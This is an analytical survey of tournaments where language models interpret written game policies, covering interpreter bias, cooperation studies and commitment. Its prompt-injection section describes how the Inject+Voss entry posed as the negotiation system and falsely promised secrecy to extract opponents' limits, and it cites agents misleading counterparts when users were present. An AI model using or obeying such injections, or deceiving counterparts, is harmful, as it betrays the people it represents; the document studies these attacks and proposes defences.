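Glass calls a policy well-founded if a finite chain of questions settles its decision against every opponent in the pool. One way to achieve this is to replace "me" with a fixed third party. Chivalry, for example, treats recipients as they would treat someone who always shares. Its decision against Mirror depends on whether Mirror would share with an unconditional giver. Mirror would, because the giver would share with Mirror, and the chain ends there. But Chivalry doesn't test how the recipient would treat Chivalry itself, so it takes from Conditional cooperator, which would have shared with it.

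Universalizability considers a population of the recipient's copies. Glass says that this also ends the chain, but it does so only if the recipient's policy already determines how it treats its own copies. In his own transcript, when the recipient is Mirror, the population consists of Mirrors, and the circularity returns one step later.

Conditional cooperator's text also contains a circle, because it defines a conditional cooperator as a policy that shares with other conditional cooperators. Its instruction to treat plausible but ambiguous cases as cooperators gives the interpreter a way out. An author could do the same for Mirror more explicitly:

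```
Share if the recipient, as dictator, would share with me.
If answering this leads back to the same question,
    assume that the answer is "share".
```

When two copies of the policy meet, the question recurs once, the second line answers it, and both copies share. Against Selfish, the question never recurs, so the policy takes. Unlike the grounded FairBot, the policy needs no random numbers. A simulated program can't tell how deep in the chain it is, but an interpreter follows the whole chain in one reading and can notice the repetition.

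An explicit default to sharing creates a new risk of exploitation. Suppose another entrant submits the same text with "take" in place of "share" in the last line. The interpreter is told to follow only the dictator's policy, so it may well apply the dictator's default. The first policy then shares and the second takes, just as CUPOD cooperates while DUPOC defects. In the dictator game, the first policy loses little by this mistake. In games where an exploited player would lose more, the author could have the policy default to sharing only if the recipient's policy does not default to taking in the same circular case.

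## Interpreter bias: what the model adds to the text

An interpreter can make the wrong move even when a policy is clear and not circular. Interpreter bias is a systematic difference between the moves a policy prescribes and the moves the model makes. It differs from ambiguity, because an ambiguous policy prescribes no single move for the model to depart from, and from random error, which favours neither move.

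In a game with two moves, researchers can measure bias by using policies whose correct move they already know:

```
lean towards cooperation =
      how often the model cooperates when the policy requires defection
    - how often the model defects when the policy requires cooperation
```

Suppose a model wrongly cooperates under 10% of the policies that require defection and wrongly defects under 2% of those that require cooperation. Its lean toward cooperation is the difference, 8 percentage points. A model that gets 6% of each group wrong makes the same number of mistakes if the groups are equally large, but it has no lean.

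Another method is to keep the policy the same and change something that shouldn't affect the move, such as the model, the size of the payoffs, the name of the game or the language of the prompt. If a clear policy then produces different moves, at least one of them is wrong. This method can reveal bias but can't rule it out, because moves that stay the same could all be wrong in the same way.

Two policies in Glass's dictator game have known correct decisions, because Generous must always share and Selfish must always take. The interpreter got all 18 of their decisions right in the original run and in both repeats with other models. These are the easiest decisions in the tournament, however, and bias in interpreting the other policies could also have distorted the ranking. If the interpreter had shared with Selfish in six rounds where the dictator's policy required taking, Selfish's total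 would have risen from 40.432 to 61.036, enough to win.

Most of the other evidence is less direct because it comes from models that played for themselves or received only a short description of a role. These studies show what a model tends to do when the text leaves the choice open, but only some show whether it would depart from a definite rule.

### Roles, rules and a pull towards cooperation

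Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5, now several generations old, could act out a role. They described cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish characters in ordinary language, such as a ruthless equities trader or a selfless philanthropist, and added a neutral control. The model played a one-shot dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, producing 32,400 observations.

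The altruistic and cooperative roles gave or cooperated most, the control came next, and the selfish and competitive roles came last. The data convincingly supported only three of the researchers' ten hypotheses, and three versions of GPT-3.5 behaved somewhat differently. The ordering shows that the model used the descriptions, but not that it changed its behavior enough, because the description of a philanthropist doesn't specify how much to give.

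Phelps and Russell also describe an earlier experiment in which John Horton gave models more definite roles, such as a player who cares only about their own payoff. The roles had the expected effects in newer versions of GPT-3 but no effect in older ones.

Models given no role to play differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models play 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot experiments. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. Over successive releases, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models.

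The models also differed in how they treated the end of a game. Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten. A policy such as "cooperate while it makes sense" could therefore produce similar play under both models until the last round. A policy author who cares about that round should mention it in the policy.

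Opus 4.6, the most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, was also the original interpreter in Glass's tournament, where it interpreted the Selfish policy nine times and chose to take each time. Its strong tendency to cooperate in its own play didn't stop it from carrying out an uncooperative policy. That tendency may have mattered in the circular cases, where the text allowed either move and the model chose to share.

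*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) likewise reports that most models can follow an explicit instruction such as "play the best response". In one of its games, two players bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each. Each player receives a share proportional to its bid and pays that bid. When Google's Gemini Pro was told to maximise its profit in the current round only, play converged to the equilibrium, in which both players bid 0.5 and earn 0.5.

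A different prompt explained that both players would gain from lower bids, and told the model to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. Bids then fell. One agent bid 0.1 against the other's 0.2, earned 0.57, and decided to stay at 0.1, although the best response to 0.2 would have earned 0.94. Yao and colleagues present this as a tendency to cooperate, but the prompt had set out a cooperative policy in some detail, so the result is better evidence that the model follows instructions. When the prompt didn't specify whether to think about one round or many, play became unstable and depended heavily on which model was playing.

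Bargaining leaves more room for a model's own habits, which can work against the person it represents. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in sales where one side had information that the other lacked. Informed sellers did worse than their buyers with all five models, and informed buyers did worse than their sellers, although standard theory predicts that the informed side will do better. With Claude Opus 4.7, the seller's normalised payoff minus the buyer's was -0.41 when only the seller was informed, +0.29 when only the buyer was, and -0.06 when neither was. An entrant whose whole policy is "get the best price" could lose from such a tendency even if the model breaks no explicit rule.

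### Recognising a famous game

A model may respond to the name of a game instead of its payoffs. Phelps and Russell describe an older experiment in which GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate in a prisoner's dilemma between friends, and at the minimum rate when the same game was about business, the environment or a workplace team.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed the wording one step at a time. Four open models from 2024 each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves, answering without written reasoning. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

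| Model | Named prisoner's dilemma | Unnamed, moves still "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Moves renamed "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 47% |

The incentives were equivalent throughout. The three larger models always cooperated when the moves had their usual names, but stopped doing so when the names changed. The smallest model almost always defected when the prompt named the game, but cooperated in about half the rounds when it didn't, so its apparently rational play also depended partly on recognizing the game. The original prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, but removing that statement made little difference. On six newly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds. The smallest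 almost always defected in four of them, but cooperated in 31% and 95% of rounds in the other two.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the models' internal activity. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate how likely each answer is after each layer. In Llama-3-8B, defection was the more likely answer through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end and fell to 39% at the last layer. This late rise disappeared when the labels were neutral. By fixing the strength of one pattern of internal activity at a single layer, the researchers could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0% to 92.5%.

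The paper argues that the size of the last layer's correction explains how much different models cooperate when they reason step by step, but its own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B ended with the highest probability of cooperation, 82%, but defected almost every time when it reasoned before moving. The paper mislabels that result as full cooperation. The manipulation of the 8B model is much stronger evidence because it changed the decision directly.

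Reasoning also weakened the effect of the wording in the other two large models, whose cooperation fell from 100% to roughly 22% and 15%. This matters for policy games because the interpreter in Glass's tournament reasons before each decision. The words can't explain every difference between models, since Affonso found a wide spread even with neutral letters for the moves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave the models no policy to follow, so their experiments don't show whether a word such as "cooperate" would override an instruction to defect. An organiser could test this by renaming the moves in both the rules and the policies and rerunning the same entries.

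### Policies that call for chance

To carry out the policy "cooperate 30% of the time", a model has to cooperate at that rate and without a pattern an opponent could predict. In a game played once, it has no earlier moves to balance against. If it interprets 30% as "usually not", it will defect on every run.

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) reports a large error in an early open model, Mistral v0.3. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time. The model could state this correctly, but without further guidance it chose heads in 77.9% of 1,000 trials. When the prompt told it to play the equilibrium, it chose heads 81.6% of the time. In rock, paper, scissors, where each move should come up a third of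 the time, the same instruction produced scissors in 74.6% of trials and rock in 6.7%.

Later models can choose moves with the right frequencies but in a predictable order. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, the three larger models chose heads about half the time in matching pennies mainly because they kept alternating. An opponent who noticed this could win nearly every round. In some runs with the models' random sampling turned off, one player won every round, although both chose heads and tails equally often. Affonso's finding that models approximate the equilibrium in this game therefore doesn't prove that they can randomise. In twelve unfamiliar games whose only equilibrium requires random play, none of the four models came close to it.

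Running code solves the problem when the probability is known. When Silva asked the model to choose by writing Python, it produced a program that called a random-number function. For the 30% policy, the program would be:

```
draw a random number between 0 and 1
if the number is below 0.3
    then cooperate
    else defect
```

Writing code didn't help the model work out which probability to use. Silva changed one payoff in matching pennies so that the model should have chosen heads one time in five, but the model still wrote the same fifty-fifty program. A policy that specifies the percentage avoids this problem. The organiser's software could also draw the random number and put it in the prompt, so that the model only has to compare it with 0.3.

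A policy can depend on a small probability. The grounded FairBot, for example, needs one to avoid an endless loop. If an interpreter treated a 10% chance as zero, a prose version of that policy would become Mirror again, with both of its fixed points.

### Payoff size, language and company

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes the units but not the incentives. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test five models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each player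 either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The full design produced 200,000 decisions.

The role effect in the table is the cooperation rate of players told to be cooperative minus that of players told to be selfish, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across payoff sizes | Role effect, two smallest sizes | Role effect, eight larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% to 45.2% | -22.2 | +20.7 |
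| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% to 68.0% | -13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% to 87.2% | -45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% to 49.4% | -91.1 | -67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% to 91.0% | -44.1 | -30.3 |

Payoff size affected every model, Grok most. The negative role effects are stranger, because they mean players told to be selfish cooperated more than players told to be cooperative. With Qwen and Grok, this happened at both small and large payoffs.

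Han and colleagues say that their data don't establish why, but misreading the penalties as rewards would produce this reversal. The move recorded as cooperation would then earn a player more whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so a selfish player should always choose it. The move recorded as defection would become the cooperative one, because both players get 6 instead of 2 if they both choose it.

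The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy because they described the numbers as penalties but told players to maximise a reward. This can't be the whole explanation, since even a complete reversal in two of the five languages would account for only 40 of Qwen's 91 points at the smallest payoffs. Some models may also have misread the other prompts, or the story may have changed how they understood the roles, since "cooperative" could mean helpful to the police in a criminal interrogation. In that last case, the instruction was ambiguous and the result wouldn't be purely bias.

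The faulty wording also limits what the experiment can show about language. The most cooperative language differed from model to model, and four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff size in English. Han and colleagues treat the five versions as different prompts, not as exact translations, so they don't attribute the differences to language or culture alone. A cleaner test would translate a policy with one correct move, have a speaker of each language check the translation, and compare the models' decisions.

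If the interpreter doesn't need to know the payoffs, an organiser can remove the influence of their size by leaving them out of the prompt, as in Glass's prompt. In a bargaining game the interpreter has to know what each item is worth, but every match can use the same scale, as in Softmax's league.

A model's behavior can also depend on whether its user takes part in the conversation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, keeping the users' preferences the same. Agents that could consult a simulated user obtained 13.7% higher payoffs on average, but they also misled or improperly pressured the other side about twice as often. When the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra payoff disappeared but the agents still behaved worse. The comparison is imperfect because agents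 without a user read the preferences in their prompt, while the others had to ask. Still, testing a policy on a model working alone may not predict how the model will behave with its user present.

### Rounds that the model declines

A safety filter can stop an interpreter from making any move. When Claude Fable 5 repeated Glass's tournament, its filter blocked eight rounds, all involving the policy Chivalry, whose text is harmless. Chivalry takes part in 17 of the 81 rounds, so the filter blocked only about half of them. Its decision must have depended on the other policy's text or on chance, as well as on Chivalry's text.

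When a model declines to answer, the organiser's fallback rule determines the move. Because Claude Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable, Chivalry played partly under a different interpreter from most other entries. Han and colleagues asked again when a reply was unreadable, recorded defection after three failures, and required such cases to stay at or below 2%. A rule like that biases the results towards defection. If Glass had counted a refusal as taking, the recipient would have lost 3.434 each time the model refused and the policy called for sharing. An entrant might lose several rounds because a word triggered a filter, even if the policy's logic was sound. Trial runs before the tournament would let entrants find and replace such a word.

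### When each side brings its own interpreter

In a tournament with one interpreter, the same model interprets every entry, but if each side brings its own, the players differ in their models as well as their policies.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers went into written instructions for the agents, which had $100 each to spend and traded without further human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

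The same people took part with the same instructions under different models, so the comparison comes close to isolating the interpreter's effect. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because the agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have found better ones.

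Haiku pursued the same goal less skilfully, which is not quite interpreter bias as defined above. "Sell my bicycle for a good price" doesn't prescribe $65, so Haiku didn't break the policy by accepting $38. The person represented may not be able to tell the difference. Participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically for both models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run.

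Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to poor instruction-following. One agent, for example, spoke as a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its owner had asked. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

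Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, reached nearly the opposite result. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so the agents bargained over $4,000. Each participant wrote one text for each role and could test both as often as they liked. Everyone had the same goal because they all earned a bonus based on the results.

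The content of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, and participants' measured characteristics explained 16.9%. Better models made little difference. Bronevetsky (2026), summarising a talk by Imas also titled "Agentic Interactions", adds that who wrote the instructions accounted for 73%. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports in its abstract that results varied at least as much between agents as between people bargaining directly, and calls the skill of writing instructions that serve one's own goal "machine fluency".

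The two experiments varied different things. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote complete bargaining strategies and could revise them after seeing simulated results. Anthropic interviewed people for under ten minutes and compared those who asked for an aggressive style with those who didn't. Its agents also had to find trading partners among more than 500 items, which gave a stronger model more ways to help than bargaining over one car did. The model probably matters most when the text leaves many decisions to it.

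*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, supports Anthropic's finding with more than 5,000 negotiation games and over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gains and extracted more from weaker opponents, so a weaker side could receive a smaller share of a larger total. An organiser who lets entrants bring their own models could play each pair of policies twice, swapping the models the second time, to separate the quality of the text from the strength of its interpreter.

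## Prompt injection by rival entries

A rival can also deliberately try to steer the interpreter. In a prompt injection, a model follows text it was given to read as if it were an instruction. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and submits the malicious instruction. In indirect injection, the user is honest, and the attacker hides the instruction in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email. In the dictator game, a rival's policy reaches the interpreter in the second way.

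### Why open policies carry the risk

The interpreter of an open policy can't disregard the instructions in a rival's text, because the text consists largely of instructions and the interpreter has to work out where following them would lead. An agent that summarises a web page needs only the information, so it can in principle ignore every instruction on the page. Mirror instructs the interpreter to apply the recipient's policy as though the recipient were the dictator, and Chivalry instructs it to adopt the recipient's policy as its own. In both cases, the interpreter has to follow the rival's instructions hypothetically and then return to the dictator's. A language model receives the organiser's rules and both policies as one continuous text, and it relies on learned habits rather than a fixed mechanism to keep them apart.

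An author gains little from an ordinary lie in this game, because each entry serves as instructions when its author is the dictator and as evidence when its author is the recipient. If an author writes "I always share" to receive shares, the interpreter will make that author share too. To benefit, the author needs text that works differently in the two roles. A forum commenter described such an entry while suggesting a rerun of the 2013 tournament with prompts instead of code. The entry would defect on its own turn, but a model reading it as the opponent's text would follow it as an order to cooperate.

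The possible gain is large. Selfish finished last in Glass's tournament, with only one share received. If its text had also induced sharing by the seven other policies that took from it, it would have scored:

```
9 × 4.111 + 8 × 3.434 = 64.47
```

Mirror won the real tournament with 59.055.

### Persuasion, collusion and attack

Not every sentence written to impress the interpreter is an injection.

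| Passage in an entry | How it can change another dictator's move | Injection? |
|---|---|---|
| An honest statement, such as "I always share" | It informs the interpreter about the author's behaviour | No |
| A flattering self-description, such as "I am kind" | It may sway a test of the author's character | No, but it is deceptive if the author's rule is selfish |
| A code word that allied entries have in common | It triggers a clause that the ally wrote | No, but it is collusion |
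| A command about what another dictator should do | It replaces that dictator's policy | Yes |

Self-flattery is the hardest case to police because honest entries use it too. Anti-exploiter tests whether one could describe the recipient as kind, cooperative or generous, which gives entrants a reason to describe themselves that way. Universalizability, an honest entry, opens with a motto about cooperating with policies that create good worlds, but the motto adds nothing to the rule below it.

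An organiser has to check whose move a sentence is meant to decide, because grammar doesn't separate legitimate instructions from injections either. Conditional cooperator's text, for example, commands the interpreter to treat doubtful recipients as cooperators. This is legitimate because it concerns the author's own move. If the interpreter also applied the command in a round where Conditional cooperator was the recipient, it would become an unintended injection.

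With a code word, the interpreter does exactly what the dictator's policy requires. Glass bans such secret handshakes as part of a wider class of policies he calls intensional, which react to features of the other player's text that have no effect on behaviour, such as labels, style or keywords. An extensional policy treats any two recipients the same if they behave the same way.

His formal definition doesn't capture this idea. It counts two recipients as behaving alike only if they make the same decisions and every policy in the pool treats them the same. If some policy treats them differently, they no longer count as alike, so no policy can fail the test. Without the second condition, a policy could fail even if it wasn't reacting to style. Mirror, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability made identical decisions as dictators, yet Cooperation coalition shared with Mirror and took from the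 other two. It was probably not reacting to style, because its rule depends on what a recipient requires before sharing, and those requirements could affect decisions against opponents outside the pool. A sound definition would have to compare behaviour against every possible opponent.

Two allies who would otherwise take from each other each gain 2.757 by sharing (3.434 received minus 0.677 given up). A reciprocal policy earns the same from any cooperative stranger, so a code word is most useful to entries that strangers would refuse. An ally can also betray the alliance by including the code word and still taking. In *The Darwin Game*, a 2020 tournament between programs, one entrant reported betraying an alliance called the CloneBot clique by submitting a different program, MimicBot. When policies are open, an entry can guard against betrayal by going beyond a handshake and testing the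 rest of its ally's text as well as the code word.

### The tiger entry

Glass's 2025 game accidentally tested the boundary between description and command. The interpreter had to answer in a set format, with one number for ME (the dictator) and one for RECIPIENT. The last line of the tiger entry used exactly that format, in capitals, to state that it always output 60 for ME and 0 for RECIPIENT.

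When anti-exploiter was the dictator and tiger the recipient, the interpreter treated this line as a description. It applied anti-exploiter's two tests of cooperativeness, found that tiger failed both, and gave anti-exploiter all 60 units.

The split alone doesn't show that the interpreter kept the two texts apart. In that round ME meant anti-exploiter, so copying tiger's line would have produced the same answer. Only the written reasoning suggests that the interpreter didn't copy it.

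Four other rounds are more informative because the interpreter followed the dictator's policy when copying the recipient's line would have produced a different split. The friend-to-all entry ended with a similar line that gave each player 30. If the interpreter had copied that line when friend-to-all was the recipient, friend-to-all would have received half, but conditional-cooperator, hard-line and intelligence each took everything as dictator. When friend-to-all was the dictator and tiger the recipient, the interpreter split the units equally, although copying tiger's line would have left tiger with nothing.

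This is mildly reassuring, but neither author was attacking anyone, since both lines truthfully describe what the author's own policy does. The 2026 versions, Selfish and Generous, are each one short sentence, so the later tournament didn't include even this accidental test.

### The MIT competition

The clearest case of one entry manipulating others comes from the MIT AI Negotiation Competition of February 2025, which Michelle Vaccaro and four colleagues describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Participants wrote prompts for bargaining agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

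The first version of the paper reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, while the later version reports 278 and 180,098. Most of the difference in negotiations comes from a preliminary round, in which agents bargained 64,262 times over a used table. In each of the final round's three exercises, each of the 197 agents negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 115,836 negotiations.

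In one exercise, agents negotiated the price of a used chair. The other two, a rental contract and an employment contract, involved several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. The researchers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created with the other side, the number of messages they needed, and the impression they left, as rated by the opposing agents.

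GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well. Warm agents reached deals more often. In the exercises with several terms, they also earned more points and created more value. Between 25% and 37% of negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the exercise. An agent without a deal claimed no value in the price negotiations and received 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the others. When negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less value and dominant agents claimed more.

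MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate the pattern. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best terms. It scored high on warmth and dominance, and did well at reaching deals and claiming value.

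These are correlations, because participants chose how warm to make their agents. People who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other respects. Participants seem to have expected the opposite, since the 157 who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first-round results.

The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, instructed the model to write out its goals, its limits, the other side's likely priorities and a plan for concessions before bargaining, and to hide all of this from its opponent. NegoMate came first in points earned, second in the impression it left and third in value created. Hiding the plan mattered because another entry could get opponents to reveal theirs.

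### How Inject+Voss worked

In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas describes his entry Inject+Voss. "Inject" refers to a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message contained a request for the opposing agent's planned offers, including its final one, and a false promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answer.

In one published example, Inject+Voss was selling the chair. It could get $40 from a shop, and the buyer could get a similar chair elsewhere for $120, so the two were bargaining over $80. The buyer opened at $100, received the message and listed offers of $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted $120 and took the whole $80.

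The second part of the name refers to the negotiation writer Chris Voss, who recommends answering a poor offer by asking how one is supposed to accept it. If the injection failed, the agent's instructions were to keep asking this question, never end the conversation, and accept only an offer that the other side had repeated five times in a row. The agent's results therefore reflect stubborn bargaining as well as injection, and the researchers didn't test the two separately.

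Their paper ranks Inject+Voss second for value claimed, although Pungas says he won that category. Inject+Voss placed in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on opponents, so it could not win the overall ranking, which counted both measures.

The competition's software probably helped the attack by how it presented opponents' messages. According to Pungas, it passed them to the model as ordinary user messages with role labels. Models learn to do what users ask, and an opponent's request arrived through the same channel as a legitimate one. This makes the attack closer to direct injection than a rival's policy in the dictator game would be.

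The researchers' instructions may also have made agents more likely to reveal their limits. They began every prompt by telling the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the participant's advice. In pilot tests, this made agents follow their prompts more closely. But an agent told to ignore what it has learned about bargaining may also ignore the rule that it shouldn't reveal its limit. Walsh gives a more general reason in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. People would probably recognise a request for their limit as inappropriate, whereas models built to follow instructions may comply unless their designers guard against it.

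Some of Pungas's other tricks didn't need injection. Agents often disclosed their limits when he pretended to have lost their offers and asked for a reminder, and they tended to honour those limits. He also tried to convince agents that they had already offered a better price, and to set off their safety training, but neither trick worked.

GPT-4o-mini's behavior is weak evidence of how easily such a message would fool a current model. In a published NegoMate negotiation, it accepted an offer of $100 just after the buyer lowered the offer to $90, and then kept bargaining. The final paper appeared in 2026, but its data are from early 2025.

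Two studies of newer models offer indirect evidence, but neither measures how often a current interpreter would obey a rival's policy. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model trained on the economic results of its own bargaining held up against hostile opponents, where general-purpose reasoning models often collapsed. Those opponents bargained aggressively but did not pose as the system. The office tasks in HANDBOOK.md are closer to prompt injection, since leading models of 2026 sometimes followed plausible requests from people without the authority to make them.

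### What the defences can and cannot stop

Glass relies first on manual screening, since his nine policies are short enough for one person to read carefully. A reviewer will notice a sentence that orders other dictators to share, but may miss a code word that looks like ordinary prose, or a phrase that happens to sway the model for reasons no reader can see. Automatic screening can instead block harmless policies, as Claude Fable 5's filter did with Chivalry. The cause is unknown, but an instruction to adopt another player's policy may look suspicious out of context.

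His second defence is to present the recipient's policy as quoted data. The software escapes any quotation marks within the text, so a rival cannot close the quotation early and continue in the organiser's voice. An ordinary program could always tell where the quoted text ends, but the format is only a strong hint to a language model, which could still follow instructions inside the quotation. Glass doesn't report what happens without this format. Quotation also gives less protection when the dictator's own policy tells the interpreter to adopt the recipient's text, as Chivalry's does.

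Translating policies into code before play keeps rival text away from the model only if no model has to read the rival's program. In the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, models did read it. Pungas recommends that a language model handle the conversation while conventional software does the arithmetic, checks the limits and stops anyone from reinterpreting an agreement. The advice is sensible, though he has a commercial interest in it because his employer, Pactum, sells automated negotiation. It wouldn't have been enough for the chair buyer, because the $120 price was within the buyer's limit and the software would have approved the deal. To prevent the disclosure, the software would have to keep the limit from the language model and tell it only whether a particular offer was acceptable.

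A similar division could work in the dictator game. In one query, the model would read only the recipient's policy and answer fixed questions, such as whether the recipient shares with someone who always shares. In a second query, which would leave out the recipient's text, it would apply the dictator's policy to those answers. An injected command could still corrupt an answer, but it could no longer directly determine the final move. However, dictators could use only tests that the organiser had thought of in advance.

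Scoring rules can also make exploitation less profitable. MIT's impression ratings did this to Inject+Voss, but the agents who gave the ratings ran on the same model that the injection had exploited. Nothing in the published design would have stopped an entry from injecting a request for a high rating. Bargaining agents can also protect themselves by walking away from an opponent who mistreats them, but the recipient in a dictator game has no alternative. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

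Softmax scores another of its games differently. Claude plays eight seats according to their written policies, and each seat's score is the median of its payoffs from individual meetings. Suppose a player gets 3 in each of 12 meetings with strangers and 50 in each of two meetings with an ally. The mean is 9.7, but the median is still 3, so the ally's help doesn't raise the player's score. The organisers also flag pairs whose payoffs with each other are far higher than their payoffs elsewhere, without changing their scores. The median protects well against a small alliance but does little against an injection that works on most opponents, because that would raise the median too.

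### Does the contest become one of adversarial writing?

When Glass announced his game on an online forum, a commenter objected that it would converge on adversarial prompt writing, "accidentally or otherwise". The most successful entry would be whatever text made a model favour it, regardless of the opponent's policy. The commenter suggested using programs, as Axelrod had, and summarising them in ordinary language afterwards.

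Glass replied that he reviews the entries by hand and rejects clear attempts at injection. He added that programs had been unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse its opponents is too hard for them to analyse.

His reply addresses deliberate attacks better than accidental ones. Entrants who can test their texts will keep the wording that scores well, whether or not they know why it works. The leader in Paradigm's negotiation contest made 61 attempts. Over that many revisions, an honest entrant could arrive at phrases that influence the model without describing a better policy, and a reviewer would see no reason to reject them.

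Glass's tournament does little to test this weakness, because nobody was revising an entry to beat the other eight. The MIT competition did test it. Injection did very well on value claimed, the one measure it targeted, but careful preparation won overall. If the prize had depended only on that measure, the commenter's prediction would have been nearly right.

Neither Glass nor the MIT researchers have measured how often a current interpreter obeys a hostile policy in an open game. An organiser could test this with little effort by adding to Selfish's text a sentence addressed to the interpreter, then rerunning the seven rounds in which another policy took from Selfish. Any round in which that move changed to sharing would count as a successful attack.

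The organiser could test for accidental influence by having someone rewrite each entry in neutral language, asking its author to confirm that the meaning is the same, and rerunning the tournament with the new texts. Repeating the original tournament several times would show how many decisions change by chance. If an entry lost many more shares after the rewriting than chance would explain, the interpreter had probably been responding to its original wording.

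## When a written policy counts as a commitment

If a rival can override a policy through prompt injection, nobody can rely on what the policy's author wrote, and that reliance can fail in other ways too. In game theory, a policy is a commitment if its author cannot depart from it when it is time to move, so that others can base their own policies on it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls realizing in graduate school that a player may gain power over an adversary by giving up some freedom, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it.

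A commitment differs from three other reasons that Ann might have for expecting Ben to share with her:

| Ann's reason | What stops Ben from taking | What Ann has if he takes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction | Nothing | A forecast that was wrong |
| A promise | His sense of obligation | A moral complaint |
| A contract | The cost of breaking it | A claim she can take to court |
| A commitment | He has no move left to make | The case cannot arise |

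A published policy may also be a promise, if Ben invites Ann to rely on it, and she would then have a complaint if he ran something else. But the obligation alone doesn't make the policy a commitment, because Ben can still break his word. Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, but this is true on all the main theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them by the source of the obligation: a special power to bind oneself, a social convention, the expectations a promise creates, or a joint commitment. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, similarly contrasts a duty to obey the rules of a practice with a direct wrong to the person whose expectations are disappointed.

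### The argument and four test cases

The argument that a published policy run by a language model is a commitment has four premises:

1. The author fixes the text before play.
2. The other players, or their interpreters, read that same text.
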